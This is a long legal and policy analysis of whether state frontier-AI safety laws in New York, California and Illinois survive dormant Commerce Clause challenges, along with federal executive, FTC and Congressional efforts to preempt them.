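The RAISE Act does not apply to "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It would not cover a frontier model that Columbia University trained purely for research, but it would probably apply if the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained such a model and let New Yorkers download it. MIT takes in billions of dollars a year, so it would count as a large frontier developer and would have to register and publish a framework.

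Public universities in other states may fall outside the act for a different reason. The act's duties apply to a "person", and the definition in the New York State Senate's text ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". This implies that a government body such as the University of Michigan isn't a person under the act. The unequal treatment therefore matters mainly to private universities.

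Courts are hostile to state laws that discriminate against out-of-state commerce. The Supreme Court has struck down New Jersey's ban on other states' garbage in its landfills and Hawaii's tax break for liquor made from local produce. A state can save such a law only by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose that a nondiscriminatory law would not serve as well. New York would struggle to justify an AI safety law that imposed stricter rules on models trained in other states, because training a model outside New York doesn't make it more dangerous.

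The universities' nonprofit status would not help the state. In Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison (1997), the Supreme Court considered a Maine property tax exemption that largely excluded charities serving mostly nonresidents. A summer camp sued because about 95 percent of its campers came from outside Maine. The Court ruled 5–4 for the camp and held that the dormant Commerce Clause protects nonprofits as well as businesses.

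New York's better argument is that the exemption isn't economic protectionism, which the Court has defined as helping local economic interests by burdening out-of-state competitors. Columbia and MIT compete for students, researchers and grants, but the exemption gives Columbia little advantage as long as no university has announced a model close to the computing threshold. The state could add that it already supervises its own colleges in other ways, although that reason doesn't appear in the act. If a court reached the question, it would probably still rule against New York, because the Maine case is so similar.

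The act's exemption for the Empire AI research consortium is safer from a discrimination challenge. In United Haulers v. Oneida-Herkimer (2007), the Court let two New York counties require trash haulers to use a publicly owned facility because the rule treated all private competitors alike. The comparison is imperfect because Empire AI's members include private universities.

A private university in another state would be the best-placed plaintiff, but only if it had a real plan to train a frontier model and make it available in New York. Otherwise, a federal judge would probably dismiss the suit because the university had not suffered or faced any injury. A commercial developer in San Francisco has the same duties as its New York competitors, so the exemption doesn't help them. The developer's complaint would be that the act treats universities better than companies, which the dormant Commerce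 Clause doesn't forbid.

Even a successful challenge would leave companies with all their duties under the act. The severability clause limits a ruling to the "part thereof directly involved in the controversy". A judge could strike the words "in New York State", which would extend the exemption to every accredited university, or strike the whole exemption, which would bring Columbia under the act. New York's highest court chose the second kind of remedy in People v. Liberta (1984), when it removed an unconstitutional exemption for husbands from the state's rape law and upheld the defendant's conviction.

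The legislature could avoid the dispute by deleting the same four words. Illinois already protects some research without favoring its own universities. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access mainly for "researching" a model, wherever the researcher works. New York's definition lacks the word "researching". The Illinois exclusion protects a developer that gives researchers access to its model, but not a university that trains one.

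Illinois could face a subtler charge of discrimination because almost every company that must pay for the audits it requires is based elsewhere, but that alone doesn't make the law discriminatory. In Exxon v. Governor of Maryland (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations in Maryland, even though the state had no oil producers of its own. Illinois doesn't exempt local developers from its requirements.

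### Pike balancing and the split in the pork case

The test for laws that don't discriminate against other states comes from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona fruit. The grower already had a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the grower and said that a law serving a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The burden a court will tolerate also depends on whether the state could achieve its purpose as well in a less burdensome way.

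In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, the justices agreed that a state may not discriminate but disagreed about the Pike balancing test. The farmers had claimed that the costs of California's rules on pig pens far exceeded the benefits. This raised the questions of whether a judge can weigh such costs and benefits at all and whether the farmers had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The table is based on the Supreme Court's official summary of the opinions.

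| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Did the farmers allege a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Law stands |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Law stands |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Law stands |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court must reconsider |

Six justices thought that judges could do the weighing, and five thought that the farmers had alleged a substantial burden. The farmers needed five justices to agree with them on both points, but only four did. According to Amy Howe, who reports on the Court, Justice Gorsuch borrowed a line from Justice Antonin Scalia and compared the weighing to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

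Some accounts of the case misstate this vote. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) states that a majority found the burden insufficient, and Arnold & Porter treats Gorsuch's passage on that point as the opinion of the Court. Only four justices joined it. In that passage, Gorsuch reasons that producers who can change their methods, run separate production lines or leave the state have not shown a substantial burden. Almost any AI company that hosts its own model could do at least one of those things.

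Lower courts may have to follow the passage anyway. When no explanation wins a majority of the justices, lower courts look for the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer on a panel transcribed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, says one could argue that the four-justice view controls even though five justices rejected it. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) also describes the test's status after the decision as unclear.

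Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position could be the most important for AI. She rejected the farmers' claim because the benefits and burdens of the pork law were not comparable, but she agreed that its costs were pervasive and fell mostly outside California. The AI laws aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which judges have weighed against commercial costs before, so she might be willing to weigh the two in an AI case. A developer with strong evidence of cost might then find five votes, although judges who weigh commercial costs against lives usually side with the state.

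### Trains, mudguards and the early internet

The cases that states have lost because of their laws' burden on interstate commerce alone mostly concern transport. Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona (1945) concerned an Arizona law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. More than nine-tenths of the state's rail traffic was interstate. The law forced Southern Pacific to run over 30 percent more trains in Arizona and cost the two railroads crossing the state about $1 million a year. The limits often determined the length of passenger trains all the way from Los Angeles to El Paso.

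Arizona argued that long trains injured crews because slack between the cars caused jolts. The trial judge found that shorter trains led to more trains and therefore more accidents at road crossings. The Supreme Court concluded that Arizona's limit on train length offered at most a slight and doubtful gain in safety, and struck it down. The Court also worried that other states could each choose a different limit.

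Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959) involved an outright conflict between state laws. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while at least 45 other states allowed straight mudflaps and Arkansas required them. A truck driving from Illinois to Arkansas had to change its equipment on the way, which could take hours, and companies that exchanged trailers could not easily keep the Illinois-equipped ones separate. The trial court found that the curved guards had no safety advantage and created new hazards by trapping heat around the brakes.

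Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that the Illinois law would have survived if the only question had been the cost of adjusting to it. That remark is a serious obstacle for a developer whose main complaint is the cost of compliance.

American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997) applied this reasoning to the internet. New York had made it a crime to use a computer to send minors sexual material harmful to them. Judge Loretta Preska of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked the law. She reasoned that website owners couldn't keep New Yorkers out, so the law would govern people in every other state. She also reasoned that the local benefit was small because New York could hardly prosecute people overseas. She thought the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules.

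Several federal appeals courts then struck down similar laws in other states, and in American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean (2003) the Second Circuit, which covers New York, thought courts would probably come to treat the internet as a subject that needs a single national rule. They have not done so. Washington's highest court upheld a state law against deceptive spam in 2001, reasoning that the only burden on senders was to be truthful. In a 2014 case about captions on CNN's website, the Ninth Circuit noted that CNN could add captions for Californians and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

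Pataki's premise that a website can't block visitors from a particular state is now weaker for services that can locate their users, though it still applies to open-weight models. The New York law in Pataki also made certain speech a crime, whereas the RAISE Act mostly requires companies to publish and file documents about their own work.

### Conflict and duplication

The AI laws resemble Arizona's train limit more than Illinois's mudguard rule. A railroad could obey every state's law, at great expense, by running trains short enough for the strictest state. A developer can likewise obey all three AI laws by following the strictest rule on each point, because no provision in one makes a company violate another. Having to send the same facts to three agencies takes extra staff time but doesn't create a conflict between the laws.

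New York and Illinois have also reduced the risk of future conflicts with other states' laws. If Texas banned the publication of test results about biological weapons, New York would seem to let a developer redact them, because it allows redactions needed "to comply with any federal or state law". Illinois's clause covers "any federal or State law", but the act uses "State" to mean Illinois, so the clause might not cover Texas law. The developer could probably still rely on the separate permission to redact for public safety.

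A true conflict would be more likely if states began to regulate how models behave. If one state required models to refuse certain questions about viruses and another barred companies from restricting scientific information, a developer could not offer the same model with the same settings in both states, and an open-weight developer could not vary the settings by state.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", and DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance except for the audit. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, a term that fits state AI legislation as a whole better than it fits these three laws.

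### The argument that the laws cost more than they return

Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. Its funds invest in AI companies, including Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, so the firm stands to gain if courts limit state regulation. In a September 2025 essay, they argue that several state AI proposals would fail Pike balancing. They mainly criticize the original RAISE Act, Colorado's AI law and a California bill on automated decisions.

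They argue that safety protocols, tests and audits burden small companies, which often have no general counsel, by taking up money and staff. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. They also count non-monetary burdens, such as attention diverted from everyday safety problems to unlikely disasters.

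They doubt the benefits because the laws regulate procedure, and they see no clear link between such procedures and better safety. They write that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

They also argue that AI companies lack the choices that pork producers had. A company can't publish a safety document about risks in New York alone, since the risks are the same everywhere. It can't raise the price of a free product to cover its costs. An open-weight developer can't withdraw from a state's market, because others can take its model there.

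Much of the argument about costs no longer applies to New York. The rewritten act omits the ban on unreasonably risky models, which Perault and Ramaswamy feared could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model. Only large developers now face the heaviest duties and the fines, and a start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can presumably afford the short reports still required. The three laws are also so similar that complying with all of them costs much less than three times the cost of complying with one.

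When one state copies another's law, the local benefit that a court weighs against the burden on commerce also shrinks, a point that Perault and Ramaswamy don't make. New Yorkers can already read the frameworks that companies publish for California, so New York's publication duty gives them less new information than it would if California had no such law. New York adds its own incident reports, its own summaries of internal risks and an attorney general who can sue. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but said that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. A judge would probably accept that as a real but modest benefit.

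William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, was concerned that some of these laws forbid a company to market a model, even elsewhere, until it has filed papers with the state. He conceded that the filing itself might not be a large burden. New York's registration duty doesn't go that far because its wording limits it territorially. The transparency report requirements in California and Illinois have no such limit, but a company doesn't need permission to publish a report.

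The strongest remaining argument is against laws that a company can't avoid by leaving a state's market, which Arnold & Porter lists among the best candidates for a challenge after the pork case. New York's act could put an open-weight developer in that position, because other people can run copies of its model in the state even if the developer leaves. The firm is unsure how a court would treat a free product. A court might regard free release as just one way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause doesn't protect, or it might ask whether the developer could realistically charge for the model or support it with advertising.

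### Weighing the Illinois audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying only on what developers report about themselves. The audit is the one major duty that Illinois did not copy from another state, so neither side can say that companies already perform it for California or New York.

The first part of the burden is the audit fee, which is unknown. If, for illustration, an audit cost $5 million and ten companies needed one, the total would be $50 million a year. The pork producers alleged costs of $290 million to $348 million, and four justices still found no substantial burden. A $5 million fee would be 0.25 percent of revenue for a company with $2 billion in revenue and 1 percent for one at the $500 million threshold. The pork producers had alleged a 9.2 percent rise in the cost of raising a pig.

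Other burdens are harder to estimate in dollars. The act's rules on auditors' expertise and independence could leave few eligible auditors, and audits would expose confidential material to outsiders. The company must also keep an unredacted copy of each report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The Illinois government can count only benefits to people in Illinois, while the burden includes costs that customers in other states pay. Illinois has about 4 percent of the country's population. If audits made everyone in the country equally safer, about 96 percent of the benefit would go to people in other states, and a court applying the test strictly would ignore that share.

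Even so, the local benefit could be large if audits prevented a disaster. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit studies. At that value, a disaster that killed 10,000 people in Illinois would cost the state $130 billion. Audits costing $50 million a year would pay for themselves in Illinois alone if they reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 2,600. For a disaster that killed 100 people there, the audits would have to reduce the yearly chance by about 1 in 26, which is hard to believe.

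The company challenging a law must show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its benefit, and the state doesn't have to prove the size of either. Mezzina says judges mostly look for warning signs, such as severe disruption or far-fetched safety claims. He cites Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which courts struck down after concluding that the trucks were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

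A company could argue that the audit's benefit is almost as doubtful. The auditor checks compliance but does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Illinois would answer that the public can't detect false or broken safety promises without an outsider's help.

Several alternatives would burden commerce less:

- Illinois could require an audit every two years, or only for models available in Illinois.
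- It could require companies to disclose whether they had hired an auditor, without requiring them to hire one.
- It could accept an audit that a company had commissioned under another state's law. SB 315 offers that kind of credit only for certain federal rules.

The last option would matter most if more states required audits. SB 315 does not prevent one auditor from doing a single examination and writing separate reports for two states, so the extra cost might be small. The other options would probably achieve less than the current law, and the question under Pike is whether the state could promote its interest *as well* by a less burdensome method.

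The legislative history also makes it harder to argue that Illinois ignored the burden. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and others. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include, added protections for proprietary information, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

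A judge could not properly weigh the burdens of the audit requirement against its benefits today. The missing facts include the price of an audit, the number of qualified auditors, whether auditors will examine models that nobody in Illinois can use, whether any company would have bought an audit anyway, and whether these audits prevent accidents. Southern Pacific won after a long trial that produced detailed findings about train lengths and injuries. A developer that sued before its first audit would have mostly estimates as evidence and would probably lose. After a few rounds of audits in 2028 and 2029, companies will know what they paid, and the published reports will show whether the auditors found anything the companies had not already disclosed.

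## The federal executive's challenges to state AI laws

The federal government can also challenge a state AI law, either by suing the state itself or by joining a company's lawsuit. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to look for suitable cases. By December 2026, that order had led to one substantial court case, over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department does not appear to have sued, or formally threatened to sue, over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

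### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In its first section, he argues that fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". He cites Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that forces bias, but he names no law that impermissibly regulates beyond state borders, and the order contains no test for deciding when one does.

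An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't repeal a state law or release a company from one, so a developer that New York sued under the RAISE Act could not use the order as a defense. Trump himself wrote that his administration would have to work with Congress to create a national standard. In the meantime, he gave the agencies these tasks:

| Task | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
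|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Announced January 9, then merged into a broader task force in the autumn |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in spring 2026, and apparently still |
| The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to states on the list | Notice due March 11, 2026 | No reported loss of funds |
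| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list appears | Not due until the list appears |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its own statute preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, not yet final |
| White House advisers recommend a law to Congress | No date | Framework published March 20 |

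The task force's only job was to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, it could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for any other reason the attorney general identifies. The task force lasted about nine months. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026), an October 13 memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters.

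Most of the new task force's announced work concerns foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters that misuse AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force also coordinates the department's "affirmative civil litigation" on AI, meaning lawsuits that the government brings itself. The department can therefore still sue states, but it no longer has a unit that works only on those lawsuits.

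Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list. The list must include any law that requires models to alter truthful outputs, and any law that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The broadband condition applies to states on the list, and the FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce publishes it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), Commerce missed its March deadline and still had not released a list after the Justice Department entered the Colorado case in late April.

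On December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order, nearly two dozen state attorneys general urged the FCC not to preempt state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*. The FCC had not yet acted, but it had already raised the subject of state AI laws in a separate proceeding on obstacles to building communications networks.

### The lawsuits against Colorado's AI Act

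Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination (results that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court in April 2026.

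Most of xAI's claims did not concern territory. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes a First Amendment claim that Colorado was compelling xAI to change what Grok expresses to match the state's view of fairness. xAI said it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain the model to comply, and argued that the disclosure requirements were compelled speech. It also argued that key terms in the law were too vague and that an exemption for AI used to increase diversity set a double standard based on race.

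According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI's territorial claim was that Colorado's law applied whenever an AI system affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. xAI argued that the law therefore regulated transactions entirely outside the state, which would violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

Suppose a Denver resident applies for a job in Dallas, and the Texas employer screens her application with a model that a California company built. On xAI's reading, Colorado's law governs the screening because she lives in Colorado. Colorado could answer that its act covered only developers that did business in the state and so had chosen to enter its market. That would connect the developer to Colorado but not the hiring decision in Dallas, so xAI had a reasonable argument about cases like this one, though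 probably not about the act as a whole.

This objection is weaker against the frontier laws because their duties don't attach to individual decisions about residents. New York requires the same framework from a developer whether one New Yorker or a million use the model. The nearest equivalent is the Tennessee lab, if a court reads SB 53 literally.

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's case on April 24, 2026. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In passages quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes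 in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the government reasoned that a developer could prevent such differences only by considering race, sex and religion when building the model.

The department did not adopt xAI's territorial claim. Jenner & Block points out that the department's complaint doesn't mention the act's effects on interstate commerce, although Trump had complained about laws that reach beyond state borders and had listed interstate commerce first among the task force's grounds for suit. The choice may be explained by a civil rights statute that lets the attorney general intervene in a private lawsuit about equal protection on grounds such as race or sex if the case is of general public importance. No similar statute covers Commerce Clause claims, and xAI was already making one.

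No court ruled on any of these claims. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. A court normally dismisses a challenge to a law that the legislature has replaced, unless the new version has the same alleged defect.

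Colorado was already reconsidering its act before the federal government sued. Polis had publicly expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had since postponed its start from February to June 2026. The lawsuit added pressure and a deadline, but how much it contributed to the change is hard to say. If states conclude that the department can win concessions by suing, even without a ruling, it has less need to prove its legal theories in court.

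The department's other known step also supported xAI. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it filed a statement of interest in August 2026 in the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Such a statement gives the court the government's views without making the government a party. Broadband Breakfast's review of the administration's year of efforts against state AI laws, published on November 29, mentions only the Colorado litigation. Without the Minnesota filing, the review isn't a complete record, but a Justice Department suit against California or New York would have been much harder to overlook.

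### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Its policy statement was due in March, but it did not vote to publish a proposal until July 1, when the vote was 2–0 (FTC, 2026). By then Colorado had repealed the version of the law that Trump had complained about, and the proposal criticized the replacement instead.

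In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose. On this view, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other objective deceives its customers, even if it is trying to comply with a state law.

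For example, an employer might ask a model to rank job applicants by likely performance. The developer, worried about liability in Colorado, adjusts the rankings so that they don't disadvantage any group. If the employer believes it is getting the model's best estimate, the FTC would say the developer has deceived the employer. In the FTC's words, a state law that requires this conduct is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

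Implied preemption means that federal law displaces a state law even though Congress never wrote that it should. A court can find it when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

The FTC's own proposal weakens the claim that companies can't obey both laws, because under it a company may avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. The developer in the example could comply with Colorado's law and satisfy the FTC by telling the employer about the adjustment. The disclosure would have to be prominent. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough, and marketing that left the opposite impression could undo an earlier disclosure.

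The FTC could still argue that such laws are an obstacle. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might say the laws push developers to alter outputs in ways difficult to disclose fully. That argument depends on how companies react to liability, so the FTC would need evidence about what developers did to their models.

A group of 21 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, also rejected the FTC's starting point. In joint comments, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that there is no neutral output for a state law to distort, because developers already shape answers through their choice of data and training methods. For example, many developers try to stop their models from helping make weapons of mass destruction, even when the training data would allow it. The comments also pointed out that the administration itself had delayed the release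 of some models because they could find cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

The FTC had not adopted the statement by late November. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while supporting new regulation, according to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'*.

### Whether the executive can displace state law without Congress

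EPIC has objected to each of these steps. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote four days after the order that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) made the same argument against the FTC, arguing that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, that Congress has declined to block state AI laws, and that an agency can't block them through a policy statement. EPIC added that the FTC was discouraging companies from obeying valid laws by threatening to penalize them if they did.

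The attorneys general argued more narrowly that because the FTC concedes the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, only Congress, by amending the Act, or a court, by interpreting it, could decide that it does. They contrasted the Act with the federal law on cigarette labels, which expressly bars states from adding their own health requirements to the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. They also relied on Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986), where the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

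EPIC is right about executive orders, but its position is too broad if it means that agencies can never displace state law. Courts have long held that a valid federal regulation can preempt state law without an express statement from Congress. The FTC can write binding rules against specific deceptive practices, but *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*, an article for IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, estimates that such a rule takes about seven years. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, by Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, also concludes that the FTC would need to go through that process and that a policy statement would not suffice. Doubts about the FTC's theory are therefore not confined to privacy groups and Democratic officials.

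The administration could make the more modest argument that the statement creates no new law and only explains an existing conflict between Section 5 and some state laws. A court would then decide for itself whether the conflict is real. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion that its approval of a drug label preempted injury lawsuits under state law, partly because the agency had not given the states a chance to comment. The FTC has given the states that chance, but the Court also wanted a sound explanation of how state law interfered with federal law. The IAPP article predicts that the government will face an "uphill battle" because Section 5 is so general and Congress clearly did not intend it to preempt state laws.

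Nobody in this dispute denies that Congress could preempt state AI laws. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to create a federal framework that prohibits preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They would have little reason to ask for that prohibition if Congress lacked the power to preempt.

### What the order could do to the frontier laws

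The FTC's theory is a weak basis for challenging SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because none of them requires a model to give or avoid a particular answer. A developer might still train its model to refuse questions about pathogens because its framework promises to limit that risk, and a user might not expect the refusal. But the framework is public, and the transparency report must describe any general restrictions on the model's use. These laws therefore produce some of the disclosure that the FTC wants, although the FTC might consider a document on a company's website too obscure. Arnold & Porter also considers that state transparency and risk-management rules can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

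The states' ban on false statements about catastrophic risk overlaps with Section 5 rather than conflicting with it. A company that lied about its safety tests could face enforcement by both the FTC and three state attorneys general.

A lawsuit is the most immediate threat, and its strongest claim would probably be under the First Amendment. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information, and the frontier laws mostly require disclosure. The Ninth Circuit has been receptive to such claims. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children.

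A developer could argue that requiring a catastrophic-risk assessment likewise forces the company to express an opinion on a disputed question. California would answer that courts allow states to require factual information about a product, and that the leading developers published these assessments before any law required them. The incident reports and registration forms would be easier to defend than the frameworks, because they contain mostly facts and go mainly to the government, apart from the public list of registrants.

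The Justice Department would have trouble repeating its Colorado strategy against the frontier laws. They have no rules about race or sex, so the department couldn't enter a case on equal protection grounds. It can sue a state whose law conflicts with federal law, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010, but there is no federal frontier-safety statute or regulation for these laws to conflict with. The government's authority to sue a state on a company's behalf under the dormant Commerce Clause is less settled.

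It would be easier for the department to support a developer that sues in its own name, as it supported xAI in Minnesota. Such a developer may be hard to find, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported state frontier laws. xAI is the obvious candidate, because it has sued Colorado and Minnesota, and has also sued California over its training-data law. The most promising target for an interstate commerce claim would be Illinois's audit requirement.

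The threat to funding would affect states but would not change any developer's duties. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays states to extend high-speed internet service. In 2023 the Commerce Department allocated about $1.9 billion to California, $1 billion to Illinois and $660 million to New York. The order targets only "non-deployment" funds, which a state can spend on purposes other than building networks, and only for states on the unpublished list. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, so a state that lost money could argue that Congress never made broadband grants depend on AI policy.

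Trump also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants, a less prominent part of the order that could matter more to developers. A state whose law conflicts with his policy could keep its money by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. Because private citizens can't sue for penalties under the three frontier laws, such a promise could suspend those penalties without repealing the law. But voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wanted the grant might not be able to make that promise on the attorney general's behalf.

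A federal reporting and disclosure standard from the FCC would be the most direct replacement for the frontier laws, because it would cover the same subject. But the FCC regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, and an AI model is not obviously any of these. The agency lost a similar dispute in Mozilla v. FCC (2019), when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down its attempt to stop states from adopting their own. The court reasoned that the FCC couldn't bar state rules in a field where it had disclaimed the authority to regulate. California kept its net neutrality law after the ruling.

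The FCC would first have to convince a court that Congress gave it power over AI developers, and then that the state laws conflicted with its standard. The start of that process is still some time away. If the Commerce Department had published its list on December 1, 2026, the FCC would have had until March 1, 2027, to open a proceeding, two months after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

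## Bills in Congress and state clauses that defer to federal rules

Congress could settle much of the dispute over how far state AI laws reach by deciding which government regulates which activity. If federal law made the reporting of AI accidents a purely federal matter, it would no longer matter whether an accident in Virginia had a link to New York. Congress could displace even stricter state rules (a ceiling), or it could set a minimum and let stricter state rules stand (a floor). By early December 2026 it had done neither, but the proposals had narrowed from stopping almost all state regulation of AI to displacing only the kinds of duty found in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

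### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze

In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced AI regulations, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. House Republicans considered reviving the idea in the annual defense bill that autumn but did not go ahead, as Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported. The moratorium would not have replaced the state laws it blocked with a federal safety rule.

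On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had asked for in Executive Order 14365. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes a four-page document that does not itself displace any state law. In it, the White House asks Congress for national uniformity, a clearer division of responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their models, and resistance to state laws that regulate model development. The last request shaped the bills that followed.

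Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years along with the restriction on states, unless Congress renewed them.

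Accounts conflict on how the draft would affect the three frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. According to Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them and would also preempt California's training-data law and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content. Her office's account is more reliable because Trahan co-wrote the draft.

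On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The risk was real because a company sued over a harmful product can often describe the fault as a decision it made while building the product.

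### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it replaces links to a state with links to interstate or foreign commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model.

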